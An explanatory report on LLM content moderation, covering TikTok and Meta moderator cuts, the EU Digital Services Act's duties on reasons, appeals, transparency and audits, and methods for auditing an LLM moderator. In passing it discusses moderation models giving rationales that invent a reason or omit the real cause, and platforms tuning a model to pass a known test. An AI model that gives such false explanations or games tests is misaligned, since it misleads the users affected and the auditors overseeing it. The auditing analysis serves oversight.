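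The next cuts were in London, where TikTok announced redundancies on 22 August 2025, a week before staff were due to start voting on union recognition. More than 400 jobs were at risk. The Communication Workers Union reported in *Tiktok Moderator Redundancies "Union Busting" And "Putting Millions At Risk"* that employees thought the AI was too weak to keep users safe. In an open letter published by Britain's Trades Union Congress, union leaders and online safety campaigners warned that up to 30 million users could be less safe and asked Parliament to investigate.

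TikTok told the House of Commons science and technology committee in October that the plans were "solely designed" to make moderation faster and more effective, and that most of those affected were not front-line moderators, The Independent reports. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, replied that the cuts seemed to contradict TikTok's recent evidence that tens of thousands of safety professionals worked around the clock, according to DIGIT.

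In a second letter, dated 7 November, TikTok argued that AI, outside specialists and more local teams would make moderation more effective. That is hard to reconcile with its plan to concentrate the work in fewer places. LBC's *TikTok boss defends AI content moderation* reports that the company gave the committee neither data nor its risk assessment. Onwurah concluded that TikTok had "come up empty", Nation.Cymru reports. The committee questioned policy directors from TikTok and Meta in March 2026 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

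TikTok's best-known figure in this dispute is that automation already covered more than 85% of its moderation work, which Sportskeeda's *Three whistleblowers reportedly allege TikTok's safety is compromised after mass layoffs* repeats from Sky News. That figure measures how much of the work the software does, and it would rise just as quickly if the software made many mistakes. Counts of removed videos rise both when detection improves and when people upload more harmful videos. Successful appeals reveal some wrong removals but none of the harmful videos that stayed up. The committee needed to know how much harmful material British users saw before and after the cuts, and how many harmless videos TikTok removed.

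Unnamed moderators at a protest told Sky News (2025) that the cuts could expose young people to more harmful content, and one added that most moderators wouldn't let their own children use the app. TikTok strongly rejected this. The moderators had seen the material, but they were also about to lose their jobs, which gave them a motive to criticise the cuts. TikTok had the data to prove them wrong but chose not to share it with Parliament. Its engineers had published promising results for its LLM cascade, but these didn't measure the effect of removing reviewers.

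Critics often point to X as a warning. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and dismantled much of its trust and safety department, one campaign group found that slurs against gay men rose by 58% and slurs against transgender people by 62%, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. But Musk also let banned users return and was more permissive about what they could post, so the increase can't be attributed to staff cuts alone. It also isn't evidence of what happens when a platform replaces its reviewers with LLMs.

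### Jobs lost and horrors avoided

The cuts continued in February 2026, when Meta ended a contract and left more than 1,000 Kenyan data annotators without work. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that by July, TikTok planned to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, and a contractor there that moderated content and trained AI for Meta planned to cut 720. Adding these numbers together would not show how many reviewers LLMs have replaced, because they include workers who weren't moderators and some of the jobs have moved instead of disappearing.

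Many people would be glad to see this job go. At one company, 140 former moderators were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. A former Facebook moderator said that users can scroll past a disturbing video, while a moderator has to watch to the end to find the exact point where it breaks a rule. Meta lets its reviewers blur images or remove the colour, though a recent Australian study questioned how much this helps.

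LLMs can reduce or increase the remaining reviewers' exposure to harmful content, depending on which posts the models handle. Meta intends to give them repetitive reviews of graphic content, which should reduce the harm to reviewers. But it has also used LLMs to clear harmless posts from the queue, which raises the share of violations among the posts that reviewers still see. If a queue of 1,000 reported posts contains 100 violations and the model correctly clears 600 of the harmless posts, violations rise from a tenth of the queue to a quarter. A reviewer who gets through as many posts per shift as before will then see two and a half times as many violations. The platform needs fewer reviewers, so fewer people are exposed, but each of them may find the work harder.

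Some of the exposure to disturbing material also moves from moderation to AI training. A person who tested safety features for Meta's AI described spending days pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile. Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme material for an early version of ChatGPT. Platforms will keep needing people to label posts, and Meta plans to strengthen its own specialist team. But AI companies increasingly want experts, sometimes with doctorates, to annotate data, so the contractors who lost their moderation jobs are unlikely to get many of the new ones.

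## Appeals, reasons and outside audit

Several users who lost Meta accounts in 2026 said they could not get a person to review their case, and outsiders had little except Meta's own figures to judge its new systems by. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses both problems by giving users in the EU a right to reasons for moderation decisions and to an appeal, wherever the platform is based, and by requiring the largest platforms to undergo outside audits.

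Suppose the classified-ads site also serves Ireland, and its model removes an Irish animal shelter's kitten advert for lacking a registration number, the reason it invented in the Hillside Rescue case.

### The statement of reasons

Article 17 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires the site to send the shelter a statement of reasons no later than the day it removes the advert. The same duty applies when a platform demotes a post, stops a payment or suspends an account, but not when it removes bulk commercial spam. The model's rationale can supply only part of the statement.

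| The statement must give | Can the rationale supply it? |
|---|---|
| What the site did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long | No, the site's records do |
| The facts the site relied on | Only if the rationale reports what really led to the verdict |
| Any use of automation to find or judge the advert | No, the site's records do |
| The rule, and why the advert breaks it | Yes, and a reader can check it against the rule |
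| How to contest the decision | No, standard wording does |

Anyone with a copy of the rules can check an explanation of why the advert breaks rule 4, without knowing what happened inside the model. It is harder to check which facts the site relied on, because a rationale can leave out the real cause of the decision. If the real cause was the adoption fee and the rationale omitted it, the site's statement is inaccurate, even if the site sent it in good faith. The shelter might then add its number and repost the advert, only to have it removed again because of the fee.

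Reasons must also be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the law sets no benchmark, which leaves platforms to decide how much detail to give. Most of the statements they file just cite a breach of their terms and conditions. An LLM could easily be more specific by naming the clause and quoting the offending words. Platforms must disclose their use of automation, but Article 17 does not require them to name the model or version, or to report the model's confidence.

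### The complaint

The shelter then has at least six months to complain to the site, free of charge, under Article 20. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the site may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means". A forum run by a small company has to give reasons but doesn't have to run a complaints system.

The law doesn't specify how much work the person must do. A reviewer who approves an LLM's draft in five seconds may comply with its wording, but people who see a single suggested answer often follow it even when it is wrong. An LLM can help by finding the shelter's entry in the register and putting it next to the advert and the rule. The reviewer should read these and the complaint before the model's original rationale.

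The Oversight Board's (2026) June decision concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that Meta had permanently disabled. Many members of the public who commented on the case thought that Meta decided bans automatically, even on appeal, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. They could not see how Meta reached its decisions, so their comments don't prove this. The Board recommended that users be able to give written reasons for an appeal, that people review the borderline cases first, and that Meta tell users what part automation played. Article 20 requires a reasoned reply to a complaint, but it doesn't explicitly require the platform to disclose how it used automation to reach that reply.

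If the platform rejects the complaint, the shelter can go to court or to an independent dispute body. The dispute body must be free or nearly free for users, and it normally has 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees, but it does not have to follow the decision.

These bodies also need to see the post. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, says that in the vast majority of account-suspension cases platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content. A model's rationale can't replace the post, because a panel that reads only the model's description can't check whether it is accurate.

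### Published error rates

Article 15 requires yearly reports on moderation from all but the smallest companies. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report twice a year, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The reports must include indicators of the automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, and the number of decisions the platform reversed after complaints. An error rate can't be calculated from rationales, however many there are, so someone has to judge a sample of the posts again.

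Article 15 itself doesn't define "rate of error", and different definitions can give very different figures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, cites a leaked Meta document according to which software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. That could mean 77% of the deleted posts were harmless, or that the software deleted 77% of all the harmless posts it checked. The second would be far worse, since nearly all posts are harmless.

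The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is a bad substitute for an error rate because it depends on who appeals. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the wronged users and 1% of the others appeal, it receives 500 justified appeals and 900 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 36% of them. The platform then starts to send fluent explanations, and only 2% of the wronged users appeal, while the rate among the others stays the same. The reversal rate falls to 18% (200 of 1,100 appeals), although the model makes as many mistakes as before.

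### The public database

Article 24 requires platforms to send their statements of reasons, stripped of personal data, to a public database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023. By early September 2026, the *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day, from 367 platforms. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The most common violation was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

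The 43% figure is a poor guide to social media. Maynard analysed the database and found that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, nearly all about product listings. The share can be much higher on social media and other very large platforms. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) studied 439 million statements from eight such platforms and found that software made the vast majority of the decisions, which the platforms applied uniformly across Europe. The database field for automation doesn't separate LLMs from older software, so neither figure measures the spread of LLM moderation.

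Platforms don't always file on time or consistently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers all 630 million statements that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the day of the decision. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days and X's was 30.9, though the law requires platforms to file "without undue delay". X sent almost no statements for the first 56 days of the period.

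The researchers also compared the database with the platforms' own reports, which for the first time followed a common format. They found that some platforms submitted contradictory information because they used different procedures for the two. Earlier, Facebook and Instagram had reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). The European Commission says that matching categories now allow such comparisons at scale. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as Sekwenz and colleagues note in their study of users' reports.

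LLMs could make the database's entries more informative. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that the database has a required free-text field for the facts behind each decision and another for the explanation. A model could fill both with specific details. But the entries leave out the post and any link to it, to protect users' privacy, so the database would seem more transparent even though researchers could not check those details.

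Trujillo and colleagues also describe projects that use LLMs to match a vague statement to the most relevant clause in the platform's terms. This makes the statements easier to read, but the clause that fits best may not be the one the platform applied.

### Yearly audits

Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. Auditors cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and their fee cannot depend on the result. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform has a month to say how it will act on the auditors' recommendations or justify not following them.

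The auditor's opinion covers whether the platform met its legal duties. An auditor could treat an inaccurate model as a failure to apply the rules diligently, or as a risk that the platform should have reduced, but the DSA sets no minimum accuracy for moderation software. None of the research described here uses an error rate for an LLM moderator from one of these audits. A yearly audit may also come too late. Meta told its staff midway through its rollout to switch from Google's Gemini to Meta's own model, and users would have learned little about the second model from an audit of the first.

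### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board, which Meta created, can examine Meta's systems without waiting for a yearly audit. When Meta announced its new systems in March 2026, Aswad and colleagues, the Board's co-chairs, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations, enforcement on a scale that people can't manage alone, less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material, and better moderation in languages with little training data. These gains depended on the systems working as Meta said they would.

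The co-chairs' concerns included trouble with sarcasm and coded language, bias, invented facts, and sudden crises that develop faster than a company can adjust its safeguards. They also worried that LLMs would in effect decide what people may say, without human rights necessarily being central to the decision. They asked Meta for regular audits of actual performance, independent oversight, and published test results from different cultures and conflict zones. Meta's average of 13% fewer mistakes doesn't meet that request because it isn't broken down by country or language.

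On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry to produce guidance for all companies that moderate with LLMs. It asked the public how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when cases should go to people, what to tell users, and how to test and audit the systems. It had not published its report by early December. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's LLM system, so it may know things that no outside researcher does. Readers will be able to check its conclusions only if Meta lets the Board publish the error rates and explain how it obtained them.

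In its reply to the inquiry, CyberWell (2026), the group that tracks antisemitism, argues that moderation has to cover usernames, comments and audio as well as posts, and that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with many followers. A test made up only of posts by ordinary users would detect neither problem.

### The human-rights critique

In Europe, the legal argument about LLM moderation draws on the right to take part in public debate. Vargas Penagos (2024), in *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?*, examines this argument under the DSA and the European Convention on Human Rights. A wrongful removal shuts someone out of the debate, but a missed attack can also drive its targets away, so a platform can't protect free expression simply by removing less. Automated tools may misread context and repeat biases in their training data. Human oversight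 is the basic safeguard, but a model's mistakes can become normal practice if reviewers are careless.

Much of this applied to older software too. A more serious objection for LLMs, raised by critics whom Vargas Penagos cites, is that the DSA leaves platforms to balance people's rights and depends heavily on users to complain. A convincing but false rationale weakens users' protection by discouraging justified complaints.

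The EFF had argued in 2020 that platforms' new automated moderation should be temporary. It now accepts that automation has become a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, set out the group's eight recommendations:

- Automation should help human moderators and not replace them.
- Companies should disclose when and how they use it.
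- They should regularly audit it for bias, especially in low-resource languages, among vulnerable groups and in conflict zones.
- Users should be able to appeal and explain the context, and people should decide the appeals promptly.
- Companies should assess how their moderation affects human rights and publish the results.
- They should hold outside suppliers to the same standards and audit them.
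- Lawmakers should not require automated moderation, directly or in effect.
- Governments should not dictate technical choices in order to favour or suppress particular speech.

The first recommendation is hard to follow at 21 million decisions a day, and human moderators also make mistakes. On Bluesky, the best LLM found several times as many violations as the existing, partly human system. The recommendation on appeals is more practical because only a small share of users appeal. It also goes further than the DSA, which requires staff supervision but lets software do much of the work.

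EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards under which companies should remove posts automatically only when they have high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process. To justify that confidence, a company needs measurements it did not choose itself.

### Auditing an LLM moderator

An auditor should start with the platform's whole output, not just the LLM's. For example, a test of TikTok's LLM alone would miss everything the platform's filter wrongly let through. The auditor, not the platform, should draw a random sample of removed posts to find wrong removals, and another of posts that stayed up to find missed violations.

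Suppose a platform receives a million posts in a month and removes 30,000. Experts judge both samples, with these invented results:

| Sample | What the experts find | Estimate for the month, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 removed posts | 150 broke no rule | 4,500 wrong removals (3,800–5,200) |
| 10,000 posts left up | 80 broke a rule | 7,800 missed violations (6,100–9,500) |

Precision is therefore 85%. The platform correctly removed about 25,500 posts and missed about 7,800, so recall is roughly 77%. An auditor who sampled only removals could have estimated precision but not recall. The sample of posts that stayed up has to be much larger because violations are rare among them. *EvoHarmBench* paid its annotators 35 cents per judgement. At that rate, having two people judge each of the 11,000 posts would cost $7,700.

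The experts need to know the language and the full policy, including any internal guidance, and should see the conversation around each post. They should not see the model's verdict or rationale, which could influence them. The auditor should publish how often the experts disagreed. If two experts differ on a fifth of rudeness cases, a small difference between two models on rudeness is very weak evidence that one is better.

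Results for each language require separate samples. A language with 1% of the posts would contribute about ten removals and a hundred other posts to the samples above, far too few to judge the results for that language. But 80 languages and ten kinds of harm make 800 combinations, and a sample of 1,000 removals for each would mean judging 800,000 posts. Auditors can't measure everything, so they would have to choose the combinations where mistakes are most likely or do the most damage, and include some languages picked at random so that the platform can't predict what they will check.

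An auditor can run a sample of posts through the model several times, then again with only a name or group changed, and report how many verdicts change. These tests are possible only if the platform has recorded which model, prompt and policy version it used for each decision.

Some of the labelled posts can serve as a fixed test that the platform must run after every change of model or policy. If the policy changes, experts must first relabel the affected posts. The yearly auditor could check that the platform ran these tests and acted on bad results. The auditor should keep other posts secret and replace them regularly, since a platform could otherwise tune its model to pass the known test without improving on real traffic.

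Outsiders also need some access, because otherwise the public has to trust an auditor whom the platform pays. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can require the largest platforms to explain how their algorithms work and are tested, and approved researchers can obtain data to study risks to society. A platform can ask to change a researcher's request if the data would expose confidential information or create a serious security weakness. The security objection is sometimes fair for LLMs, because people who see a model's scores can use them to disguise banned posts. It is a weak reason to withhold error rates by language, which would help evaders much less. Researchers could examine posts on a secure system and publish only totals.

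### One model checking another

Judging thousands of posts is slow, so auditors may want an LLM to do some of it. *Can't LLMs do that?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop on this at Delft University of Technology in February 2025. Twelve specialists in law, social science and computing worked in three teams to write prompts that an LLM might use to label content for a DSA audit.

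The participants preferred open models, which let others repeat the work, and settings that reduce randomness. They recommended giving a model one task and a few categories at a time, and testing the same question in different words. Definitions taken from the law worked well, but rare legal terms could confuse the models. A "not applicable" option also caused trouble, because a model might choose it whenever it was slightly unsure. The participants wanted people to check the output, and some doubted whether the models were neutral.

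The workshop's advice is sensible, but the workshop didn't measure whether following it makes an audit more accurate. None of the twelve participants listed auditing as their field. They also wanted models to explain their labels as a form of quality control, but a model can give a convincing explanation for a wrong label.

Auditing is also difficult because models tend to make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules and the platform's model catches 750. The auditor's model also misses a quarter of violations, and people check every post that either model flags. If the two models' errors were independent, the auditor's model would find about 188 of the 250 missed posts. If it tends to miss the same posts as the platform's model, it might find only 100. The auditor would then know of 850 violations and report that the platform caught 88% of them, when the true figure is 75%. The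 independence rules in Article 37 cover the auditing firm, not its software, so they do not clearly prevent an auditor from using the same commercial model as the platform.

An auditor can still save work with an LLM by correcting its results against human labels, a method that statisticians call difference estimation:

corrected rate = LLM's rate on all posts + (experts' rate − LLM's rate on a random subset)

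For example, an LLM might check 100,000 posts that stayed up and label 0.60% of them as violations. In a random sample of 5,000 of those posts, it labels 0.56% as violations and the experts label 0.86%. The corrected rate is 0.60 + (0.86 − 0.56), or 0.90%. The correction works even if the LLM misses the same violations as the platform, because the experts judge the sample without regard to what either model flagged. But the more often the LLM disagrees with the experts, the less precise the estimate is, and the more posts people have to judge.
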